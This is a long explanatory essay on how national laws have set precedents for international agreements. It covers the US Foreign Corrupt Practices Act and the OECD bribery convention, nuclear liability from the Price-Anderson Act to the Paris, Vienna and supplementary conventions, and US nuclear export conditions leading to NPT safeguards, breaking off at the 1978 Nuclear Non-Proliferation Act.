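# How national laws set precedents for international agreements on global catastrophic risks

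## How a national law can shape an international agreement

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could cause serious harm to people across the whole world, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The United States Congress defined the term similarly in a 2022 statute, as the risk of events severe enough to harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. Fallout and viruses cross borders, so no government can protect its people from such dangers by regulating only its own territory. Governments nevertheless often act at home first, because a legislature can pass a statute within a year, while a hundred states may need decades to agree on a text.

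An international agreement quite often follows a national law or policy on the same danger. Congress capped the liability of nuclear plant operators in 1957, and western European states signed a treaty on nuclear liability in 1960. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the convention banning them opened for signature in 1972. Congress suspended American nuclear tests in 1992, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted a comprehensive test ban in 1996. The national actions did not necessarily cause the agreements. Diplomats may already have been working on an agreement when the legislature voted, or one event may have alarmed every government at once.

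A national measure is a statute, regulation, official guideline or formal government decision by one country. It serves as a template if negotiators reuse its wording, structure or numbers in an international text, and as a precedent if other governments only cite or follow it. This kind of precedent does not bind other states, unlike a court's precedent, which can bind later judges. Treaties can also influence national laws. An implementing law, which a legislature passes to carry out a treaty already agreed, is evidence of the treaty's effects, not its origins.

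### Treaties, guidelines and custom

A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that ratify it, once it has entered into force. Delegations first negotiate a text and adopt it, either by vote or by consensus, meaning that no delegation objects. Governments then sign the treaty, which does not yet bind them to its terms but does require them to refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose. A state agrees to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which means completing the process its constitution requires (in the United States, the consent of two-thirds of the Senate) and depositing a formal document. The treaty enters into force only when it meets its own condition for doing so, usually a set number of ratifications and sometimes ratification by particular states.

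Negotiators adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of these rules, in 1969, but it needed 35 ratifications and did not enter into force until January 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, though American officials accept many of its provisions as customary international law. A treaty does not bind states that have not joined it, so a government that wants to spread its own rule has to persuade other governments to consent.

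States endorse non-binding instruments, such as guidelines, principles or accords, without a legal duty to comply. No parliament has to ratify them, so governments use them when they are in a hurry or when a treaty would fail. A state that ignores one risks embarrassment and perhaps some loss of trust. Some of these texts later become binding, when negotiators turn them into a treaty or when individual legislatures enact them.

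States also make unwritten law, known as customary international law, when they generally follow a practice in the belief that it is law, rather than just from habit or courtesy. A national measure can start such a practice. In September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the United States controlled the oil and minerals under the seabed off its coasts. Other coastal states made similar claims, and negotiators put the rule into a convention in 1958. In 1969 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, treated Truman's proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject.

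Practice also affects how written treaties are interpreted. Under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention, treaty interpreters must consider later practice in applying a treaty if it "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". For instance, the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members. Council members came to treat an abstention as compatible with that requirement, and the International Court of Justice accepted that reading in 1971. One party's statute does not establish such agreement by itself, because it shows only how that party reads the treaty.

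### Five routes from national to international rules

The simplest way for a national law to shape an international agreement is for negotiators to copy it. Delegates who need a text look for an existing one, and a statute that has been in use for some years gives them definitions and a structure. Wiener (2001), in *Something Borrowed for Something Blue*, called this "vertical legal borrowing", to distinguish it from the better-known borrowing between national legal systems. The article's chief example is emissions trading, in which polluters buy and sell permits. The United States had used it against acid rain before it entered the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Wiener favours such borrowing but warns against doing it carelessly, because a legislature can impose a permit scheme on every polluter in its territory, whereas a treaty reaches only the states that agree to join. Wiener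 considers the omission of developing countries Kyoto's major flaw and blames it on borrowing without adaptation.

A national law can also change how the parties to an existing treaty interpret it. The German jurist Georg Nolte led a long study of this for the International Law Commission, the UN body of experts that drafts and clarifies international law. The Commission's 2018 conclusions count the acts of legislatures and courts, as well as those of diplomats, as practice that can inform a treaty's interpretation. They also allow a party's silence to count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. A state that passes a law based on a contested interpretation therefore forces the other parties to object or risk being taken to accept it. National laws on space mining have put the parties to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty in this position.

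Conditions on trade or market access need less diplomacy. The political scientist David Vogel named the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state whose emission limits for cars were stricter than those of the rest of the country. Carmakers could not afford to give up so large a market. Having built cars to the Californian standard, they had less reason to fight the same standard elsewhere, and other jurisdictions adopted it. Anu Bradford, a law professor, described a Brussels effect in 2012. A company that must satisfy European Union rules to sell in Europe will often find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than two. Bradford's conditions are strict:

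- The regulator must govern a large market and have the expertise to police it.
- It must actually choose strict rules.
- The thing it regulates must be unable to move away, as consumers are and capital is not.
- The company must have no cheap way to run separate versions.

Companies that have already adjusted may then ask their own governments to adopt the European rule, so that competitors at home bear the same cost. *Channeling Unilateralism* (Gardner 2015) lists the convergence that Vogel and Bradford describe as one way a state acting alone can strengthen the international order. Both effects can occur without a treaty, though, and a government whose rules spread through the market may see less reason to negotiate one.

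Governments can deliberately use access to their exports or markets to get other states to accept their standards. Under a supply condition, a state exports goods or technology only if the recipient accepts stated safeguards, as nuclear exporters have done since the 1950s. An importing state can instead restrict goods that do not meet its standards, as the United States did with tuna from fleets that killed too many dolphins. *Transnationalism, Unilateralism and International Law* (Shaffer and Bodansky, 2011) records that in 1998 the United States joined several Latin American states in an agreement that turned voluntary limits on dolphin deaths in the eastern tropical Pacific into binding ones.

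Bargaining is the route in which a state deliberately seeks an international agreement. In *Unfriendly Unilateralism*, Hakimi (2014) argued that when one state deprives another of a benefit, sometimes in breach of its own obligations, the pressure helps create law as well as enforce it. In Hakimi's opening example, the Security Council demanded from 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid. Several states went beyond the Council's sanctions with their own asset freezes and financial restrictions. Hakimi reads this as an effort to hold Iran to a stricter rule than the existing one, and in June 2010 the Council authorised a broad range of the measures that states had begun on their own. Iran accepted tighter limits in a 2015 deal, which the United States abandoned in 2018.

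A legislature can start international negotiations by passing a law. A 1989 US law required the State Department to open negotiations on protecting sea turtles and banned shrimp imports from countries whose fleets did not protect them. Shaffer and Bodansky note that the results differed by region. Countries in the Americas concluded a binding sea turtle convention in 1996, while countries around the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia signed a memorandum that had still not led to a binding treaty by 2011. The same US law applied to both regions, so the difference in results came from the other countries involved.

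A national law can also lead to an international agreement through the companies it regulates. These companies normally want the law repealed, but if they cannot get that, they want foreign rivals to carry the same burden. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre traced this pattern in American rules on endangered species, air pollution and fisheries. Environmentalists wanted an international rule because it protected more of the resource, and industry wanted one because it removed the advantage of unregulated competitors. Together they often pushed for economic restrictions against countries that resisted. DeSombre's account also helps to explain why some national measures don't lead to international agreements. If a rule costs powerful domestic firms nothing, they have no reason to lobby for a treaty.

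### When acting alone is defensible

International lawyers tend to distrust unilateral action, in which one state acts without waiting for others, because strong states can use it to impose their preferences. Daniel Bodansky, a specialist in international environmental law, defended some unilateral action in a 2000 article. Bodansky saw it as a matter of degree, ranging from a state pursuing a purely national policy to a state promoting an international norm. When governments cannot agree, the realistic alternative to one state acting is that no state acts. For such cases Bodansky suggested, in a line that Gardner quotes, that a less pejorative word for unilateralism is "leadership". Bodansky would judge each action, and each failure to act, by whether it advances the desired goal.

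That test leaves room for abuse, since the acting state usually chooses the goal. Bodansky's later article with Shaffer argues that international law should guard against self-serving rules while still allowing experiments that other states might learn from. The tuna dispute was a reasonable test of this approach. After joining the 1998 agreement, the United States continued to refuse its "dolphin safe" label to tuna that complied with the agreement. Mexico complained to the World Trade Organization and won the first round in 2011. In response, the United States kept its labelling rules but improved them, and the organization's appeal body accepted the amended version in 2018.

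Hakimi is more permissive and argues that even unlawful pressure can benefit international law when the formal process is stuck. Gardner accepts that the approach favors wealthy states, which export their own priorities along with their rules, and calls it a second-best solution in a world of unequal states. This objection is especially strong for catastrophic risks, because the states best able to act alone are often the ones that own the dangerous technology.

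### Bribery abroad: one law and all five routes

Bribery of foreign officials is a useful case to study, although it is not a catastrophic risk. The American law, the treaty and the twenty years between them are fully documented, and the record shows which of the five routes operated and which did not.

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act came out of the Watergate affair. Investigators looking for illegal campaign contributions found secret company accounts. Some of the money had gone to foreign officials, and no American law specifically prohibited such payments. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what public companies disclose, offered lenient treatment to firms that came forward. About 450 admitted to more than $300 million in bribes, according to Randall (1997), in *Multilateralization of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*. United Brands, a banana company, had paid the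 president of Honduras $1.25 million for relief from an export tax. The aircraft maker Lockheed had paid officials more than $100 million, with some of it going to the prime minister of Japan.

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977. It makes it a crime to give a foreign official anything of value to win business, and requires companies listed on American exchanges to keep books in which they cannot hide such payments. The senators behind it were thinking mainly of the Cold War. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster, 2017) shows from the hearings that they feared bribery by American companies would topple friendly governments and confirm what communists said about capitalism. Several also expected the law to give the United States more leverage to negotiate an international agreement.

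For a long time, the United States could not get other countries to agree to ban foreign bribery. It pushed hardest at the UN, where the draft agreement collapsed over Cold War disputes and over whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. In world trade talks, other governments said corruption was not a trade issue. When American negotiators tried again in later rounds, other states asked for better access to the American market in return, and the United States refused. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, had adopted a general principle against bribery in 1976 but did nothing to follow it up. Germany and Britain, among others, permitted bribery abroad and let companies deduct the bribes from their taxes.

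American companies complained about the bribery ban. In a 1981 survey by government auditors, more than 30 percent of those with foreign business said it had contributed to lost sales. Yet Congress did not repeal the Act, and scholars disagree about why. The political scientist Ellen Gutterman argues that a deep American norm against corruption made repeal untenable even if the Act hurt trade, since no legislator could defend a vote for bribery. Brewster thinks the norm alone could not have kept the Act in place, and points out that successive administrations limited its burden on companies. Between 1977 and 1996 the two responsible agencies brought only 40 cases and settled most of them for small sums. The two explanations are more compatible than Gutterman and Brewster allow, because the norm blocked repeal while weak enforcement gave companies much less reason to keep asking for it.

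Congress returned to the subject in 1988, in a large trade act that kept the bribery ban but clarified it and added two defences. The act also urged the president to negotiate an agreement among the members of the OECD and required a progress report within a year. The president could lawfully have ignored the call to negotiate, which was a "sense of the Congress", a formal statement of opinion. But Congress had named a forum that included the other big exporters and not the Cold War blocs.

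General Electric changed sides after it was penalized $68.5 million in 1992 over alleged bribes of $11 million on a sale of aircraft engines to Israel. The penalty was by far the largest under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act up to that time. Jack Welch, the chief executive, decided that the company would stop paying bribes altogether, and General Electric concluded that its competitors should have to stop too. It lobbied for this at home and through the International Chamber of Commerce, along with Boeing, the drug maker Merck and others. This closely matches DeSombre's mechanism, although it took fifteen years and a prosecution to start.

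Randall thought in 1997 that the United States should support the anti-corruption efforts of countries whose officials took bribes instead of continuing to press other industrialised states to copy the American law. By the end of that year, the industrialised states had agreed to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which opened for signature in December and entered into force in February 1999. The convention addressed the fear of being undercut by requiring that five of the ten largest exporters, together accounting for at least 60 percent of the ten's combined exports, ratify it before it took effect.

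The Convention copies both parts of the 1977 Act, obliging each party to make bribery of foreign officials a crime and to outlaw the off-the-books accounts that hide it. American negotiators also secured broad rules on jurisdiction, under which a slight physical connection to a country's territory is enough for its prosecutors to bring a case. State practice contributed almost nothing, because for twenty years the United States was the only state with such a law, and it could not create customary international law alone against the open policy of its main competitors. Market access mattered in principle from the start, because the Act covered foreign companies with securities registered on American exchanges, but prosecutors hardly used that power until the treaty was close.

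Brewster's main finding is that officials held back while enforcement would have hurt only American firms, then increased it once the other exporting countries had agreed to the same rule. From 1997 to 2016 the agencies brought 428 cases. The average of the ten largest penalties rose from under $10 million in the earlier period to $484 million. Seven of the ten later penalties were against foreign companies, the largest being $800 million against Siemens of Germany. Brewster attributes the change to the treaty's effect abroad. Foreign governments could no longer dismiss American prosecutions as one country imposing its morals on others, and they had promised legal assistance, so the agencies could get evidence that had been out of reach.

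The timing does not fit the argument perfectly. Press reports that Brewster cites for the first increase come from March and May 1997, months before the Convention opened for signature. Officials seem to have acted when agreement looked likely, before any other country was legally bound. Completed cases stayed at five a year or fewer until 2001, which Brewster attributes to the time it takes to gather evidence overseas. By the record year of 2010, with 56 cases, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was also contributing. This law against corporate fraud gave prosecutors new tools and led many companies to report themselves. The treaty explains the willingness to pursue foreign firms better than it explains the number of cases.

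Most other parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention did far less than the United States to enforce it. Well over half had never prosecuted anyone for foreign bribery by 2014, and Brewster concludes that the Convention worked mainly by enabling the United States to police the rest. That arrangement depends on continued American interest. In February 2025 President Donald Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, saying it damaged American competitiveness, the same complaint companies had made in 1981. The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under narrower guidelines.

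### Four questions for each case

One test of whether a national law shaped an international agreement is whether the law came first. Comparing the dates of the vote and the signature is not enough, because negotiations may have begun before the vote, and a law that looks like a forerunner may have been passed to implement the agreement. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 preceded the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention by twenty years. The OECD had adopted a general principle against bribery in 1976, but it was not binding, and the United States had pushed for it.

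Shared structure, unusual phrases and identical numbers are better evidence that a national law shaped an agreement than a shared aim, since any two bans on bribery will resemble each other. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention both pair a criminal ban with bookkeeping rules, which is distinctive enough to suggest that the Act served as a template. The Convention also influenced the Act. It covers bribes for any "improper advantage", and Congress added similar language when it amended the Act in 1998 to implement the Convention.

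Negotiating records are the best evidence that an agreement borrowed from a national law, followed by legislators' statements and participants' recollections. On bribery, the American side is well documented from a unanimous Senate resolution of 1975 onwards. Some of the detail about the final years comes from Brewster's interviews with Frank Vogl of Transparency International, an anti-corruption campaign group, and Michael Gadbaw of General Electric. Both organisations had lobbied for the treaty, so the two men may give lobbying too much credit.

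Changing attitudes to bribery are a serious rival explanation for the treaty. During the 1990s economists stopped treating bribes as a harmless way to ease business, and in 1996 the World Bank's president called corruption a cancer. Bribery scandals at home also made it awkward for the French, German and British governments to defend bribery abroad. Brewster grants that the United States was not mostly responsible for the change of opinion, but holds that the treaty would almost certainly not exist without the American statute. Both claims can be true. The statute had been in place through two decades of failed talks, so it cannot explain why they succeeded in 1997, but it does explain why American negotiators were still pursuing a treaty, with a model to offer and the support of large companies, when European governments needed to be seen to act.

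## Nuclear accident liability: the Price-Anderson Act and the treaties that followed

Liability law determines who compensates people harmed by a reactor accident. Before 1954 this was hardly in question in the United States, because the federal government ran every reactor and bore the cost of any accident. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and operate reactors under licence. Accident victims could then have sued the operator under ordinary tort law, along with the firm that designed the reactor, the contractor that built it and the manufacturer of any part that failed.

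### Why the industry wanted a limit

Companies planning reactors began asking insurers for $50 million to $100 million of liability cover soon after the 1954 Act. *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* (1959), a paper from the American insurance industry, says that insurers anywhere would then have offered at most about $20 million on one risk. Insurers had no accident statistics from which to calculate a premium, and they feared claims under many policies at once if the operator and every supplier each bought cover. American insurers therefore formed pools, in which each company took a share of the risk, and sold a single policy that protected a plant's operator and all its suppliers. By 1957 the pools could offer $60 million.

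Manufacturers thought this was far too little. In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. One reactor order could have ruined a company like General Electric. Industry spokesmen told Congress that such an accident was extremely unlikely, but that companies would leave the business unless Congress limited their liability. These claims are in some tension, although a prudent firm may refuse even a tiny chance of ruin. The Supreme Court accepted the industry's account when it upheld the limit in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

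Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, *Public Law 85-256* (1957), to "protect the public" and encourage the industry. The operator of a large reactor had to buy all the private insurance on offer, which was $60 million. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed to pay claims above that, up to another $500 million, in return for a small annual fee. The Act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, the sum of the two, which was about a twelfth of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case. If claims went higher, a federal court could divide the money among the victims.

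### The Act and the two conventions

Western European states signed the Paris Convention in July 1960 through the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), which became the OECD the next year. A sixty-nation conference adopted the Vienna Convention, which was meant for the whole world, in May 1963, after more than four years of preparation by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments were slow to ratify both. Paris entered into force in April 1968, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (1968), and Vienna in November 1977, according to the IAEA's *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1996).

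| | Price-Anderson Act, as passed in 1957 | Paris Convention, 1960 | Vienna Convention, 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Anyone liable under state law, but the operator's insurance and the federal indemnity pay | The operator alone | The operator alone |
| Must victims show fault? | Depends on state law | No | No |
| Cap for one accident | $560 million for a large reactor | 15 million units of account, each worth a dollar; a state may choose another figure, but not below 5 million | A state may set a cap, but not below $5 million |
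| Insurance duty | The operator must carry the cover that the Commission requires | The operator must hold insurance or other security up to the cap | The operator must hold the cover its state specifies, and the state makes up any shortfall to the cap |
| Time limit for claims | Depends on state law | Ten years from the accident; a state may add a limit of at least two years from discovery of the damage | Ten years from the accident; a state may add a limit of at least three years from discovery |

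An operator has very few defences under the Paris Convention. Faure and Vanden Borre (2008) note in *Compensating Nuclear Damage* that operators are not liable for damage from war or an exceptional natural disaster, but are liable for damage from terrorism.

The main difference between the American law and the treaties is whom victims can sue. If a faulty pump causes an accident, for example, victims can sue only the operator under either treaty. The operator can recover the money from the pump's manufacturer only if their contract allows it or if someone caused the damage on purpose. Lawyers call this legal channelling. Under the American law, victims can sue the manufacturer too, but the operator's insurance and the government's indemnity pay the damages. This system, called economic channelling, protects the manufacturer's money up to the cap, but the manufacturer may still have to defend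 itself in court.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), a reissue of the convention's official notes, gives two practical reasons for legal channelling: it avoids complicated lawsuits between the operator and its suppliers, and it lets insurers commit all their capacity to one policy. One objection is that a supplier who cannot be sued has less reason to be careful. Defenders replied that operators would pick the suppliers with the best safety records, which assumes that operators can judge a supplier's safety before an accident.

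### How much the Europeans borrowed

The 1957 Act left American reactor makers exposed abroad, because its cap and indemnity covered reactors that the Commission had licensed. The makers hoped to sell heavily in western Europe, where the United States and Euratom, the new atomic energy community of six states, planned a million kilowatts of American-designed reactors by the mid-1960s. In 1959 the Commission and the State Department reported to the National Security Council that the liability problem could "materially interfere" with reactor sales. James Lay, the council's executive secretary, circulated their report in the *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. Unlike the companies in DeSombre's cases, which wanted their foreign rivals to face the same burdens they did, the reactor makers wanted foreign governments to give them the protection they had at home.

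The United States was an associate member of the OEEC, so its officials could legitimately be involved in the drafting. According to an earlier memorandum from Lay, they followed the work "with interest" in the first half of 1958, and the Atomic Energy Commission reported that they were helping with it by that summer. In September the Commission's chairman, John McCone, urged the IAEA to address liability for the rest of the world. The OEEC draft was nearly final that autumn. The Atomic Energy Commission noted at the time that it made only the operator liable and barred suits against suppliers. It therefore gave suppliers more protection than Congress had.

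The origin of legal channelling is disputed. *Nuclear Liability* (Abraham) traces channelling in general to the United States and credits a 1959 study by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, with turning the economic version into a legal one. But the OEEC draft already contained the legal version in 1958. The study's ideas may have circulated before publication, but insurers are at least as likely a source. *From lobbyists to backstage diplomats* (Kyrtsis and Rentetzi, 2021), which draws on the archives of the reinsurer Swiss Re, found that the insurance pools had settled on channelling early.

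William Belser, who led the European insurers' committee on atomic risks, wrote to an OEEC consultant about nuclear cover in February 1957, seven months before the Price-Anderson Act became law. Insurers also advised ministries and testified before parliaments, but were at most observers at the treaty talks. They wanted to grant cover once per installation, rather than for each accident, so that they could decide after an accident whether to insure the plant again. The OEEC refused in 1959. The IAEA's drafters accepted a version proposed by Archibald Batten, a British insurer, which Kyrtsis and Rentetzi count as a victory for the insurers. But the Vienna Convention as adopted sets its minimum liability per accident, as governments had wanted.

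Germany, Switzerland and Britain all passed nuclear laws in 1959, when the American Act was two years old and the OEEC draft was in circulation. Germany followed the American model most closely, with economic channelling, a federal indemnity for the operator and a liability cap of 500 million marks. The American indemnity was $500 million, worth about four times as much. Germany, Austria and Greece reserved the right under the Paris Convention to leave suppliers liable so long as the operator's cover or the state paid, and Germany kept economic channelling until it ratified in 1975. Switzerland made the operator alone liable. Britain required its licensees to cover £5 million (about $14 million at the time), which was close to the Paris Convention's 15 million and far below the American $560 million.

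The American law therefore came first, and Kyrtsis and Rentetzi describe it, together with the Euratom Treaty of 1957, as the background to the Paris and Vienna drafts. But it was not a template. The Paris Convention has different figures and a different central rule, and in 1960 it lacked the layer of government funds that the American law provided. A group of Paris signatories came closest to the American arrangement in 1963, when they agreed in the Brussels Supplementary Convention to add public funds, up to a total of 120 million units of account.

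The treaties may instead have resembled the Act because every country with reactors had the same shortage of insurance. The fire at the Windscale reactor in northern England in October 1957, a month after Congress had acted, made the danger plain to European politicians. Insurers who worked across borders would probably have proposed something similar without an American statute. The Act is better described as a precedent than as the cause of the treaties, because it showed that a legislature would accept a cap on liability in exchange for guaranteed compensation. American exporters and the officials who supported them probably did more than the Act to get liability onto the agenda in Paris and Vienna.

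### An exception for American law

The United States joined neither convention. Joining would have required Congress to override state tort law and remove the right to sue suppliers. The treaty sums were also tiny by American standards, so American victims had little to gain. Many other countries stayed out as well. Faure and Vanden Borre cite a 1999 count in which only five of the ten countries with the most nuclear capacity belonged to the international system, though several of the others had adopted similar principles at home.

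American law moved further from the treaties in 1975, when Congress began replacing the government's indemnity with money from the industry. Under the amended Act, every reactor operator must pay a share after a serious accident at any plant. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put the total available at $15.5 billion, with $500 million from insurance at the affected site and $158 million from each of 95 reactors.

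The Chernobyl accident of 1986 exposed the weakness of the treaties. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention and paid foreign victims nothing. Governments responded by revising the system, and in September 1997 they adopted the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage. Each member guarantees a first layer of compensation, normally 300 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. If damage exceeds that amount, all members contribute to a common fund. The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* also allows states that joined neither Paris nor Vienna to take part if they declare that their national law complies with an annex.

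The annex requires legal channelling, which would have kept the United States out again. Article 2 of the annex solves this by treating a national law as compliant if, on 1 January 1995, it already met certain conditions:

- It imposed strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for an accident that did substantial damage off the site.
- It required that anyone other than the operator who was held liable be indemnified.
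- It made at least 1,000 million special drawing rights available for an accident at a civil power plant.

Only the Price-Anderson Act fitted this description, and the date prevented any other country from passing a similar law to qualify. The article is better evidence of national influence than anything in the Paris or Vienna texts because its conditions amount to a summary of one country's statute. But the influence was narrow, since American negotiators obtained permission to keep economic channelling while every other new member had to adopt legal channelling. Chernobyl explains the decision to negotiate but not this clause.

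The United States ratified the Convention in May 2008. The implementing law required nuclear suppliers to pay the American contribution to the common fund, which is reasonable because they benefit most when foreign customers accept the treaty's rules. To enter into force, the Convention needed five members with a combined 400,000 megawatts of thermal reactor capacity, and Japan's ratification met that condition, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2015). The Convention took effect in April 2015, almost eighteen years after its adoption.

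### India's attempt to keep suppliers liable

India's parliament passed the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act in 2010, as the government was opening the country to foreign reactors after a nuclear agreement with the United States. Many legislators had in mind the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands. Only weeks before the vote, a court had given the company's Indian managers two-year sentences. The Act made the operator pay victims first, as the treaties do. It also let the operator recover what it paid from a supplier of defective equipment, whether or not their contract allowed this, and left room for claims under other laws. Abraham points out that holding suppliers liable made financial sense, because India's operators were all state-controlled and foreign suppliers were likely to have far more money.

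India ratified the Supplementary Compensation Convention in 2016 and maintained that its law complied with the annex, but suppliers were not persuaded. Westinghouse and the French company EDF negotiated for years over large plants without reaching a final contract under the 2010 Act. Russia continued building reactors at Kudankulam under an earlier agreement. World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* says the operator's right to recover from suppliers is a barrier to investment and departs from international practice.

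In December 2025 parliament replaced the law with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. The new Act lets an operator recover from a supplier only if a written contract provides for it or if someone caused the accident on purpose, the same two cases as in the Convention's annex. It also removes claims under tort or general law, according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025). Sharma (2026), in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, argues that the Act both simplifies and weakens liability.

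Besides the treaty, the Indian government was under pressure to attract private investment. It wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, up from about 8.8, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, and it is relying on private companies to help build it. For nearly ten years after ratifying the Convention, India kept a law that did not match it, and it changed that law when it needed the investment.

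## Nuclear exports: from American supply conditions to international safeguards

A country that wants nuclear power usually has to buy its first reactor abroad, and the seller attaches conditions. For about twenty years the United States was the main supplier of reactors and fuel outside the Soviet bloc, so it had much more influence over these conditions than over liability law.

The conditions exist because the same plants can serve civil and military purposes. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make uranium for a bomb. Reactors produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract from the spent fuel. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection used to check that a state is not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. Plant operators record how much uranium and plutonium enters, leaves and remains. IAEA inspectors compare these records with what they count, weigh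 and sample, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. The inspectors try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb.

Inspectors cannot stop a diversion themselves. Their findings go to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

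Some safeguards cover only the items a supplier has exported, while full-scope (or comprehensive) safeguards cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities. Under the narrower kind, a government can lawfully run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one. Exporting countries argued about this difference from 1974 to 1992.

### From a ban to a bargain

Congress first tried to keep nuclear technology within the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited American officials from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had worked on the wartime bomb project. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952.

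In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different policy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. The United States would help other countries develop nuclear power, and a new international agency would supervise the material. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in August 1954. Section 123 of the new act allowed major nuclear exports only under a written agreement with the recipient government, which had to guarantee that it would maintain the agreed safeguards, not use the supplies for weapons or any other military purpose, and not pass them on without permission. Turkey signed the first of these "123 agreements" in 1955. American officials had the right to inspect what the United States supplied.

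The IAEA opened in 1957, and its statute allows it to take over the inspections under a bilateral agreement if both governments ask. The United States and Japan transferred their inspections this way in 1963, and other American partners followed. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Strulak 1993), by the Polish ambassador who chaired that group's 1992 meeting, reports that Euratom carried out the inspections for exports to its own members. Importing governments probably found an international inspector easier to accept than an American one, and other exporters could use the same inspectors.

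American conditions spread easily in this period because there were few alternatives. Government plants in the United States made almost all the enriched uranium on sale outside the Soviet bloc, so a country could avoid American terms only by choosing a reactor that ran on natural uranium. Canada supplied India with one, the CIRUS research reactor, as aid and without safeguards. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), which is based on newly opened British archives, attributes the lack of safeguards partly to timing, since the two governments agreed on the transfer before the IAEA existed. When India then looked for a power reactor, the United States convened a group of Western suppliers to coordinate their terms. France insisted on deciding case by case, and the group produced no common system.

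The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, made safeguards on exports a treaty obligation. Under Article III, paragraph 2, parties may not supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. This is close to the American rule of 1954, but with international inspectors instead of American ones. It is also narrower, because the treaty applies only to nuclear explosives, while section 123 excluded every military use.

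Paragraph 1 went beyond American export law by requiring each party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The Soviet Union particularly wanted international inspectors in West Germany, while Euratom's members did not want a second set of inspectors in plants that Euratom already checked. The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 left Article III blank because of this dispute. The version of January 1968 let states conclude safeguards agreements as a group. American law therefore explains the condition on exports well, but the broader duty in paragraph 1 owes at least as much to Soviet worries about West Germany.

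The two paragraphs gave countries an incentive to stay out of the treaty. A country that joined had to open all its civil plants to inspectors, while a country that stayed out could buy the same reactor and open only that reactor. India, Pakistan, Israel, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were all outside the treaty in the 1970s. Exporters also disagreed about which equipment the treaty covered. In 1971 some of them formed the Zangger Committee, which drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export requires safeguards.

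### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, which used American heavy water. India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and described the test as a peaceful explosion. At the end of July, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and planning staff discussed holding a meeting of suppliers. American officials decided against working through the Zangger Committee because it was tied to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France refused to join, and a suppliers' agreement without France would have been of limited use.

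The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to talks on nuclear exports. The seven countries met in London from 1975, became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and had eight more members by 1977. They soon agreed that importers must physically protect supplied material, control its resale and promise not to use it for explosions. They also agreed that importers would need permission to enrich uranium above 20 percent in supplied plants, and that suppliers would use restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology.

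The Group could not agree to require full-scope safeguards. Before the meeting of September 1975, British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour and thought two more would agree if France did. The British officials suggested an alternative called "contamination", under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. American officials doubted that it would work, but hoped that France would dislike it enough to accept a compromise. In November the French government accepted the guidelines without a full-scope requirement. The IAEA published them in February 1978 as a non-binding instrument from fifteen governments.

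### The American law of 1978

A month later, on 10 March 1978, President Jimmy Carter signed the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act*. One section lists conditions for each American export. The treaty shaped this part of the law, since the list begins with the safeguards that Article III requires.

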